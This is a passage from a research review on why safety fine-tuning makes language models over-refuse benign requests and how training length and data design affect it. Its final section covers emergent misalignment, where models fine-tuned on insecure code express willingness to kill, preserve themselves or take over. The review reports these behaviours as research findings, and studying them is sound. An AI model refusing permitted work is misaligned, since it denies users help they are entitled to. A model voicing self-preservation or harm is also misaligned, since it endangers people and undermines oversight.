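| Refusals and SafeChain answers | 79.5% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Refusals and the model's own benign answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, SafeChain answers and benign halves of boundary pairs | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the SafeChain row comes from one seed, the other rows are averages of two, and the refusal sets differ slightly between rows. The sets differ mainly in how the researchers handled prompts that Qwen3-8B had failed to refuse when they were building the data.

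Every recipe that reduced XSTest refusals also lost most of the gain in general safety. Models trained with these recipes gave unsafe answers 18.5 to 20.6% of the time, only a modest improvement on the untrained model's 26.3%. Training on political refusals made the model safer on other topics mainly by making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

The SafeChain model also refused 13.2% of the safe XSTest prompts but 53.0% of the benign political questions. Adding about 5,000 benign questions from boundary pairs to this recipe cut the refusal rate on the political questions to 4.6% and left the XSTest rate unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the other model in the study, the same change cut refusals near the boundary from 82.0% to 28.7%, while the XSTest rate went from 18.0% to 19.2%.

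Longer training made the model refuse more benign political questions near the refusal boundary when the training data included none. In one comparison, a model trained without these questions refused 32.94% of them after four epochs, and the rate reached as high as 49% during training. When the data included boundary questions, the rate fell to between 3 and 8%. A developer who watched only XSTest could therefore see over-refusal improving while the model became less willing to discuss the topic it was trained on.

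This matches the explanation that refusals spread to similar requests. Political questions closely resemble the refused requests, so every refusal keeps affecting them. SafeChain prompts mostly counteract this effect on general subjects, but counteracting it on politics requires benign political questions.

Replacing SafeChain's benign answers with Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same prompts also lowered XSTest refusals after four epochs, from 15.2% to 5.2% with one refusal set and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Unsafe answers rose modestly. The comparison changes two things at once, because the model's own answers had been screened for refusals and SafeChain's had not.

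Another arm added 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "targeted killing" in an international relations paper. This also cut XSTest refusals sharply. The paper reports in its text that unsafe answers fell, but in a figure caption that they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because the refusal-only runs had almost no unsafe answers left to remove.

### Over-refusal before the target

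A model can also over-refuse well before training makes it acceptably safe. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) tracked this early part of training in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* and found over-refusal even in models whose training data never paired a harmful prompt with a refusal.

The researchers trained four base models without instruction tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 toxic prompts. Two of the methods paired each toxic prompt with a harmful answer and penalized the model for producing it. The simpler penalty was $-\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the model's probability of the harmful answer. The other pushed the model's next-token predictions away from the harmful tokens and from tokens with similar meanings. A third, existing method paired the same toxic prompts with refusals and trained the model on those.

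Early checkpoints rarely refused safe prompts, but they weren't very safe. Over-refusal and safety both rose as training continued. When Lu and colleagues plotted one against the other for Llama 7B and 13B, the checkpoints from all three methods fell along the same curve. The trend was similar in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Lu and colleagues concluded that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal. A safer reading is that over-refusal can occur without them, though they could still contribute when present. Either way, the result counts against the idea that over-refusal comes only from stock refusal phrases spreading from one prompt to another.

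However, the curve provides little evidence about overtraining. After about 500 training steps under either penalty, a moderation tool judged all of Llama 7B's answers to 518 toxic prompts safe. Three epochs over this dataset take about 650 steps, so only the last quarter of the run came after the model had clearly reached the target.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* found the same joint rise when the training data included refusals. (Lu is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.) After three epochs, its smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave safe answers to only 72% of toxic prompts but already refused 27% of the safe XSTest prompts. If the target is 90% safe answers, this model had a serious over-refusal problem without being trained past the target.

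The tendency to refuse also spread before it became visible in the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the total probability that the same model gave to a list of stock refusal phrases. During standard safety training, this probability rose sharply on harmful prompts, safe prompts that resemble them, and 300 ordinary instructions, so the earlier result with the hurricane question was not specific to that prompt.

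When a first stage taught the model to separate harmful prompts from safe ones that look similar, later safety training raised the refusal probability only for the harmful ones. With this first stage, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score barely changed, from 95% to 94%, but its refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 7%. Refusals on OR-Bench, whose prompts weren't used in the first stage, also fell, from 66% to 29%. The common curve that Lu and colleagues found can therefore change, and it seems to depend on how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt when refusal training begins.

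### The first hundred steps

The finest-grained curves come from Zbib and colleagues, who trained five models that can use Arabic only on refusals, for up to 100 steps of 32 examples each. They tested checkpoints every five steps at first, using 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign prompts written by people. They trained all of the weights, which was not done in the political run.

| Step | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful refused | Qwen2.5-7B: benign refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful refused | Llama-3-8B: benign refused |
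|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 8.2% | 79.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 9.4% | 92.7% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 18.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 98.0% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 65.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 94.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Zbib and colleagues used 90% refusal of harmful prompts as an illustrative target. Qwen2.5-7B passed it by step 10, when its refusals of benign prompts had risen by about 10 points. Those refusals rose another 77 points by step 100, so 88% of the increase came after the model had met the target. That share was 82 to 87% for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and ALLaM, an Arabic model. The fifth model, Fanar, went from refusing 87.5% of harmful prompts to refusing 99.9% between two checkpoints, so the step at which it crossed 90% is unknown.

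The answer depends heavily on the target. If the developer requires 99% instead, Qwen2.5-7B first reaches it at step 20, and only about a third of the increase comes later. Per percentage point gained in refusal of harmful requests, the increase was by far the largest over the last few points. Whether that part of the increase counts as overtraining depends on whether the developer wanted those points.

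The pattern is close to what the similarity account predicts. Between steps 0 and 10, Qwen2.5-7B's log-odds of refusing benign prompts rose by 0.58 units for each unit increase in its log-odds of refusing harmful ones. The ratio was 0.71 from steps 10 to 15 and 0.58 from steps 15 to 20. This is surprisingly steady, although these are log-odds of average rates and so only roughly correspond to the effect on any one prompt. The two kinds of refusal rise together in log-odds, even though in percentages harmful refusals look nearly complete by step 15, when benign refusals are only starting to rise quickly.

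These runs were very short, with ten steps covering only 320 examples. Llama-3-8B went from refusing about a quarter of benign prompts to refusing all of them in five steps. The political run saved its first checkpoint after the model had seen about 40,000 refusals. LoRA at that learning rate changes a model more slowly, but most of the transition probably still happened during the first epoch, before that checkpoint.

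The same sequence might not hold in ordinary safety training, because when a model trains only on refusals, nothing in the loss discourages it from refusing everything. *C-ΔΘ* found the same problem at the end of its refusal-only runs. Zbib and colleagues therefore also trained each model on a mixture of 70% benign examples and 30% refusals, and tested three checkpoints from each run.

Longer training affected the models differently. ALLaM refused 19.4% of benign and 86.2% of harmful prompts before training, 39.9% and 98.2% at step 50, and 19.5% and 92.4% at step 200. Training past step 50 thus removed the added refusals of benign prompts but kept part of the increase in refusals of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 10.6% of benign prompts before training, 35.1% at step 50, 42.4% at step 200 and 37.1% at step 313. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on benign prompts similarly rose and then partly fell.

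Despite these differences, the benign and harmful refusal rates almost always moved together. Across the five models, both rose or both fell in nine of the ten intervals between consecutive checkpoints, and in the tenth each changed by less than one point. More training moved the models up or down roughly the same curve, and the mixture alone did not determine the direction. The main uncertainty is that each of these runs used a single seed.

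### Scaling up preference data

In preference training, over-refusal has sometimes appeared well after most of the safety gain. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) varied the number of DPO examples for four Llama and Qwen models that already had safety training. The prompts were mostly jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get around a model's refusals. Each example paired a safe answer from another model with an unsafe answer from the model being trained.

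Three of the models made most of their safety gains in the first 2,000 examples. Over-refusal on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, where it began to climb after 2,000 examples and passed 20% at around 4,000. Llama-3.1-70B is a fairly clear case of extra training causing extra refusals after the model had gained most of the safety benefit.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard subset. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even at 100,000.

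Training length does not easily explain the gap between the two largest models. Both were trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 64. Assuming one pass through the data, Llama-3.1-70B had taken about 60 steps when its refusals passed 20%, while Qwen-2.5-72B took about 1,560 steps without a similar rise. The models are nearly the same size, so something in their earlier training must have mattered more than the number of DPO steps.

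The extra prompts in the larger datasets came from three other collections, so the content changed along with the amount. The study also identified refusals by keyword, which could miscount them if DPO changed the models' phrasing.

Other comparisons of final models also suggest that more safety data need not increase over-refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied safety DPO to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found over-refusal rates of 0.0 to 1.6% on XSTest, averaged over three seeds. Training in stages made the models considerably safer and left over-refusal at or below 1.1%. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models trained to reason before answering and found that over-refusal rose only slightly when the number of safety examples increased from 100 to 1,000.

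XSTest may be too easy to reveal the over-refusal that Llama-3.1-70B showed on OR-Bench, and neither study tracked a training run past its target. Still, given their results, it is hard to argue that improving safety through preference training must cause over-refusal.

### Why later training goes in different directions

Much of the disagreement makes sense if refusals and benign examples pull on the same safe prompts at different times. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, worked out the pull from refusals. For a safe look-alike, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts changes it by

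$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ \bar g\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts. The other two are the gradients that the look-alike would produce if the model were learning to refuse it or to answer it. The brackets measure how well the directions line up. If $\bar g$ looks more like refusing the safe prompt than like answering it, the step makes refusal more likely.

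Chen and colleagues measured these gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts all pointed in similar directions, and those directions were closer to the gradients for refusing the harmless look-alikes than to the gradients for answering them helpfully. Correctly labeled look-alikes in the training data therefore have to counteract a push toward refusal. Removing the shared refusal directions from the look-alikes' gradients reduced over-refusal in all three models tested, which gives this explanation some experimental support.

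The equation also suggests that when a model trains only on refusals, over-refusal rises quickly and then flattens, because $\bar g$ keeps pushing safe prompts that resemble harmful ones toward refusal but shrinks as the model learns. Benign examples push the other way. If their push lasts longer than the one from refusals, over-refusal peaks and then falls, as it did in ALLaM and on XSTest in the SafeChain run. If the benign examples are too unlike the safe prompts being refused, over-refusal can keep rising, as it did near the political boundary. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation of the timing, but it fits the supervised runs better than a rule that more epochs mean more refusals.

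The effect of training also depends on how often a model refuses beforehand. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models for five epochs on the same 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts fell from 73.5% to 34.0%, while Gemma-7B-it's rose from 37.8% to 41.9%. Benign examples can help more when a model already over-refuses heavily, so the same training can reduce over-refusal in one model and slightly increase it in another.

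Together, these experiments suggest that over-refusal usually begins before a model reaches the target behavior. Qwen2.5-1.5B already refused more than a quarter of the safe XSTest prompts while it was still unsafe by most standards. Training past the target can make over-refusal far worse, especially when the data contains only refusals, but most of the increase comes soon after the target is reached. In the Arabic runs, Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing 92.0% of harmful prompts to 99.9% in 30 steps, while its refusal of benign prompts rose from 18.4 to 90.8%. The benign refusal rate rose only four more points over the next 60 steps.

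## Experiments that change the refusal data instead of the length

The runs that over-refused most were long, but they also trained on many similar refusals and few or no benign examples. If the data caused most of the over-refusal, a developer could fix it by changing the data, without stopping training earlier. To test this, researchers have to change the data while keeping the amount of training fixed, which is difficult.

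Suppose a developer mixes 1,024 ordinary instructions with 256 refusals and trains for ten epochs in batches of 64, for a total of 200 updates. Increasing the refusals to 2,048 raises their share of the data from 20% to 67%, but it also lengthens the run to 480 updates. If the model trained on more refusals then refuses more safe prompts, the cause could be the larger share, the additional refusals or the 280 extra updates. The developer could keep the total at 1,280 examples by replacing some instructions with refusals, but then the model sees fewer ordinary instructions.

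### Repetitive refusals

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how repetitive refusal data is. One measure is token entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary. The answers in WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, had an entropy of 9.18, against 12.05 for general instruction data. If the unit is bits, the WildJailbreak answers are as varied as text drawn evenly from about 580 tokens, and the general data is as varied as text drawn evenly from about 4,200. The paper also measures the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, which was 4.8% for WildJailbreak and 20.5% for the general data.

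WildJailbreak was the most extreme of the three safety datasets by both measures. The other two had entropies of 10.05 and 11.11. The general data also contains a good deal of Spanish, judging by its most common phrases, and mixing languages raises its entropy regardless of how repetitive refusals are. Refusals are clearly more uniform than ordinary answers, but the reported figures overstate how much.

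Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B with different shares of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% at a 40% share, and about half of that increase had occurred by a 10% share. Each run used 100,000 examples, so the number of updates should have stayed the same, though they don't report the number of epochs. This is good evidence that the mix of training data affects false refusals even when training length is fixed. It doesn't show that repetitive wording caused the increase, because a larger safety share also means fewer ordinary examples.

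A 63% refusal rate on safe prompts is also odd for a model trained on no safety data. The model could have inherited refusals from earlier training, but *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78% of a much harder set of benign prompts. Some refusals may have remained in the general data, although none of its most common phrases is a refusal.

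The most likely explanation is the measurement. Liu and colleagues define the figure as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts", which differs from a refusal rate. Elsewhere they report an XSTest score of 0.51 (higher is better) for a 1B model trained on a full instruction mix with roughly 11% safety data. If that score is a compliance rate, the model refused 49% of safe prompts, a smaller share than the model trained without safety data. The figure's upward trend is therefore more believable than its level.

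#### The variance penalty

The same paper also tried to reduce over-refusal without changing the data. A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most across prompts. As the safety share grew, one of the main directions turned away from where it lay in the model trained without safety data. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of damage and added a term to the training loss:

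$$L_{\text{VCL}} = -\,\frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_d}$$

Here $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$th direction, with directions ordered from largest variance to smallest, $d$ is the number of directions, and $k$ is a small number (2 to 4 works well). The fraction is the share of total variance in the top $k$ directions.

With this term, the 1B model's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and an 8B model's rose from 0.56 to 0.89. Resistance to harmful prompts also improved, and general knowledge scores barely changed. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the training objective as well as the data. It is much less clear why the term works. The abstract describes it as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the minus sign in the formula means that concentrating variance lowers the loss. The section that derives the formula also describes the term as encouraging concentration.

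Liu and colleagues never trained on more varied refusals, and they doubt that doing so would help much. They argue that a refusal has to be direct and unambiguous, which leaves few ways to word it.

### Explaining instead of refusing

Kim and Kim (2026) tested the wording of refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining why the request is harmful, then trained four base models on the same prompts with the statement, the rationale or both. Every comparison used 1,024 ordinary instructions, 256 safety examples, ten epochs and a constant learning rate, so the runs being compared had the same number of epochs and updates.

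Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on both parts and 29% after training on rationales alone. The other three models improved by 24 to 28 percentage points. All four rationale-only models complied with at most 6% of plainly harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks about as well as models trained on both parts.

In the most tightly controlled comparison, Llama's false refusals fell from 61% to 40% when the refusal statement was moved from the beginning of the answer to the end, with nearly the same text and the same number of updates. Kim and Kim also cut the rationales to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement. Llama then refused 26% of safe prompts, compared with 52% after training on statements alone, so answer length doesn't explain the results either.

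Repetition explains part of the effect. Replacing the usual statements with 15 different wordings reduced false refusals by 16 points in Llama and 14 in Mistral, but by only 6 in Qwen and not at all in Gemma. In the opposite test, Kim and Kim put the harmless phrase "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, which raised false refusals by 11 to 27 points across the four models. Once a model has learned to produce a fixed opening for anything that looks risky, the opening seems to trigger a warning.

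The models' confidence in the first token fits this. On harmful prompts, the entropy of Llama's first token was 0.04 after training on both the apology and the rationale, and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. A model trained to open with an apology is almost certain to refuse before it has written anything about the request.

The scoring probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat. The judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an apology or a caution, even when the model then gave the information. A model trained to apologize first is bound to score badly under that rule. Kim and Kim compared the judge's ratings with human ratings and found good agreement, but only on answers from a rationale-only model.

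#### More safety data, more updates

Kim and Kim also increased the number of safety examples while keeping ten epochs, so their experiment has the confound described at the start of this section. The update counts below are calculated from the dataset and batch sizes. The last three columns show the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused.

| Safety examples | Share of data | Updates | Statement only | Both parts | Rationale only |
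|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 200 | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| 512 | 33% | 240 | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 320 | 76% | 64% | 29% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 480 | 84% | 65% | 30% |

All three models in the first row already refused at least 94% of harmful requests, so the lower rows show the effect of training well past that level. Training with bare refusal statements raised over-refusal by 32 points, while training with rationales hardly changed it, even though the prompts and the number of updates were the same. So for Llama, more updates were not enough to cause more over-refusal.

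In the other models, training on rationales alone kept over-refusal lower throughout than training on bare statements, but in Gemma and Qwen it did little to slow the rise in over-refusal as the dataset grew. Between the smallest and largest datasets, false refusals rose by 7 points in Mistral, 8 in Gemma and 11 in Qwen with rationales alone, and by 15, 10 and 11 points with bare statements.

### Harmless words in harmful requests

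Refusals can also spread through harmless details in the training prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that most of a harmful request is harmless. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and retrieving papers. Training pairs all of this with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless part a refusal trigger, and they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt as a safe request that kept the trigger.

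Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these safe rewrites of harmful requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When benign examples had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of them, but only 45% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. The model refused safe requests more often when they were closer to the harmful ones, as the similarity account predicts.

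The remedy was to train the model to answer the rewritten requests helpfully. Xue and colleagues trained on the same refusals plus either 248 of these requests or about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. With the Alpaca instructions, the uncensored Llama refused 57% of ordinary chat prompts and 96% of grade-school math problems. With the rewritten requests, it refused 21% and 1%. Attacks on one harmful-prompt benchmark succeeded 86% of the time before training, 1.4% after training with the Alpaca instructions, and 8.0% after training with the rewritten requests.

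This comparison did not clearly hold training length fixed. The paper reports neither epochs nor steps, and one pass over 22,000 examples takes about 89 times as many updates as one pass over 248. It is also strange that a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions refused nearly every math problem. The Alpaca examples may have had little influence on that run, which would make it a weak baseline. Xue and colleagues say their method brings refusals below the untrained model's level, but it did so on none of the five benign benchmarks with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and on only one with each of the two other training methods they tried.

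A smaller comparison in the study is more convincing. Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser rewrites of the same requests, which should leave the amount of data about the same. The refusal rate on ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose rewrites and to 60% with the loosest. A few hundred loosely related examples did about as badly as 22,000 generic ones, so how closely the benign data matches the refusals seems to matter more than how much of it there is. The boundary pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues used on political questions worked in the same way.

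### Borderline examples

Yuan and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried adding safe prompts that look dangerous. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, they trained Llama-3-70B to break off and refuse at any point in a harmful answer. Average success across six kinds of attack fell from 70.6% with ordinary safety tuning to 8.8%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced false refusals to 18.0%, while attack success rose only to 13.2%.

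The original run trained on about 63,000 examples for two epochs in batches of 128, or roughly 984 updates. Adding 200 examples increased that by about three, so shorter training cannot explain the 46-point drop.

The test was easy, however, because Yuan and colleagues evaluated the model on the rest of XSTest, whose prompts follow the same few patterns as those in training. If all 200 added prompts were safe, only 50 safe prompts remained for testing, and the 18% refusal rate represents nine refusals, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

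Zhang and colleagues tried borderline examples on a larger scale. They trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without another 1,300 safe prompts that look harmful. The answers to these prompts explain which readings of the request are safe and help with those. On test prompts from the same source, the added examples cut Llama-3-8B's outright refusals from 43% to 1%. On the hard part of OR-Bench, which comes from a different source, they cut refusals from 55% to 35% for Llama-3-8B and from 47% to 23% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models were at least as safe with the added examples as without them on all four harmful-prompt benchmarks.

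If the number of epochs was the same, training on the larger dataset took about 11% more updates, so over-refusal fell despite slightly longer training. The difference between the two tests also suggests interpreting the older XSTest result as a sign that borderline examples help most with prompts similar to them.

### Separating length from composition

In Kim and Kim's four models, replacing the usual refusals with rationales removed 43 to 52% of false refusals on XSTest at equal training length. Rationales that named the specific request removed 50 to 67%. Training on the borderline examples in *FalseReject* removed 36 to 52% of false refusals on OR-Bench in the two larger models. Better data probably removes about half of over-refusal without shortening training, and more when the benign examples closely match the prompts the model wrongly refuses.

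That still leaves a lot of over-refusal, and we can't tell from these experiments how much of it comes from training length. López-Ávila and colleagues come closest to varying data and length independently, comparing several data mixes after one, four and twelve epochs. But the mixes differed in size and were not perfectly matched in other ways, and most of the increase in over-refusal had probably happened before the first checkpoint.

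Kim and Kim's setup would need only a small extension. With 256 safety examples, 24 epochs take 480 updates, the same as ten epochs with 2,048. Because the learning rate was constant, the epoch 10 checkpoint of a 24-epoch run could serve as the short run. An experimenter could train on refusal statements and on rationales, each with and without matched benign examples. The benign examples would replace ordinary instructions to keep the total at 1,280 examples. Frequent early checkpoints would show when each model reached the target, and several seeds would show how much of any difference was noise.

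For bare refusal statements, the short run should produce about 52% false refusals in Llama, while the 2,048-example run produced 84%. If training for 24 epochs on the small dataset also produced about 84%, the extra updates would be enough to explain the increase. If the rate stayed near 52%, the increase would have to come from the additional refusals or their larger share of the data.

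## How a narrow trait spreads as fine-tuning continues

Over-refusal mostly spreads to requests that resemble the training data, whereas emergent misalignment spreads to subjects that seem unrelated to it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) described the first case of such misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to preserve itself or take over the world. The training data contained no such statements, and a model trained on secure code didn't make them.

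The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original figure of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

A popular explanation is that the model learns a character along with the skill. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of people, and a malicious programmer is more likely than a helpful one to hand over sabotaged code. Making the malicious character more likely therefore lowers the loss on every training example, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

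*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found an internal feature that fits this idea. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that pushed the original model toward misalignment when amplified. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that try to recast the assistant as someone else.

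This explanation doesn't establish when the misalignment develops. If the model learns the task by taking on the character, misalignment should rise with the skill, and stopping early would avoid the misalignment only by giving up the skill. Overtraining matters only if the model first learns the task narrowly and later drifts toward the broader character.

### Insecure code, checkpoint by checkpoint

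Schreiber and Goldstein tested the timing on twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on 5,400 coding examples for 43 steps, in batches of 128, and ran the same training on secure code as a control. They tested for misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

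After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B ended up significantly less aligned than their secure-code controls on both seeds. They are two of the largest models in the set. Across all thirteen models, including GPT-4o, the alignment gap correlated with parameter count at $r = 0.67$, though the few largest models account for most of the correlation.

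Seven runs ended with a statistically significant gap. For each one, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint where the gap was not yet significant and called that checkpoint safe.

| Run | Gap at the end (points out of 10) | Last safe step | Share of coding skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
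| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |

In five of the seven runs, the last safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of the skill, and the average was 93%. In the clearest case, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly everything after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples. On the first seed, the gap stayed near zero until then and widened sharply afterwards. Nearly all of the misalignment therefore appeared after the model had reached the target, during about the last four fifths of the run.

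According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a similar order of events when they broke the change in behavior during such training into parts. Changes in style and persona peaked first, and alignment degraded last, about 97% of the way through. The loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total change, so someone watching the model's general behavior could easily have missed it. The two studies agree on the order but differ on how much warning a developer gets, since the safe checkpoints in the table fall about halfway through training on average.

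#### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

GPT-4o also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. It still refused 98.1% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, while the control refused 99.0%, so a test of refusals alone would have shown almost nothing wrong.

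OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not choose an earlier checkpoint. They first split the data into a series of shorter jobs, but small jobs had no measurable effect and large ones jumped past the transition. They then trained in a single run at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of the coding skill, and its alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

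Assuming the number of steps stayed the same, the learning rates in this run added up to about 3% of the usual total. That much training was enough to produce nearly all of the skill, while about three quarters of the misalignment came from the rest of the usual training. This supports the overtraining explanation using a different method, but it is only one run at one reduced learning rate, and part of the gap remained.

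### How safe the safe checkpoints were

A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large if the measurement is noisy, and some of these measurements were very noisy. Llama-3.1-70B finished one run with a gap of 0.99 points and counted as unaffected because its p-value was 0.051, while Qwen3-30B-Base finished with a gap of 1.00 and counted as misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap of 1.34 on one seed but counted as unaffected, with a p-value of 0.205.

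The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on the seed that counted as misaligned. If the earlier checkpoints were equally noisy, a checkpoint with a gap of 1.7 points could have passed as safe. Some models may have excess noise because the scoring discarded answers that the judge took to be code.

The search also favored late checkpoints. It worked backwards from the end of the run and stopped at the first checkpoint that passed, so one lucky measurement was enough to select a late checkpoint, even if an earlier one had failed. In three of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint came at step 28 or later. In the two runs where it came at steps 32 and 36, the test detected misalignment only at the very end, which could mean a late change or a slow drift that became large enough to detect.

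"Safe" is also relative to the secure-code control, which was not always well aligned itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after training on secure code, without any hostile prompt. (The cutoff was a score of 3 or lower.)

The most telling check used system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to try to bring the misalignment back. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code control and 74% for the fully trained model. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage in DeepSeek-V3.1.

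In Qwen3-235B, by contrast, most of the tendency was already in place at a checkpoint that had passed as safe, but it didn't show under ordinary prompts. With three hostile prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the control. Of the two consistently misaligned models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 gives good evidence that the trait itself formed after the skill.

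### When the trait arrives with the task

Training on bad medical advice left much less opportunity to stop before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the twelve open models on reckless answers to health questions, and all twelve became misaligned on the same sentence test. The last safe checkpoint came no later than step 4, after an average of 38.6% of the progress toward the target behavior. No model had a safe checkpoint with 90% or more of that progress, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint.

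Part of the contrast with code comes from how progress was measured. In the coding runs it was the share of the final skill, as tested on new problems, while in the medical runs it was the share of the total drop in training loss. Loss can keep falling long after a skill has leveled off, so a medical model at 39% by this measure may have learned much more than 39% of the behavior. The sentence test also covers harm and human safety, so some of what was counted as misalignment was probably the recklessness the training was meant to teach.

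TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is further from the medical training. Seven of the twelve medical models became less truthful on it, and stopping early avoided this in four of those seven while giving up no more than 10% of progress.

Truthfulness also fell in thirteen of the coding runs. Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping early avoided the loss in eleven of them and kept 99% of the skill on average. However, in five of those eleven, the checkpoint that avoided the loss came at step 36 or later, including two at step 40, three steps from the end. Those five runs may have been only marginally untruthful, and they are weak evidence of when the problem started.

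In the other two runs, stopping early didn't work. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's last safe checkpoint was at step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the coding skill. For the rest of the run, its truthfulness and its skill had a correlation of 0.89. Llama-3.1-70B was still safe at step 12 on one seed but had not yet learned any of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that such models learn something general, such as "be deceptive", and write insecure code as a special case of it, which is roughly what the persona explanation predicts.

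#### Misalignment and the training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the logarithm of the loss fell.

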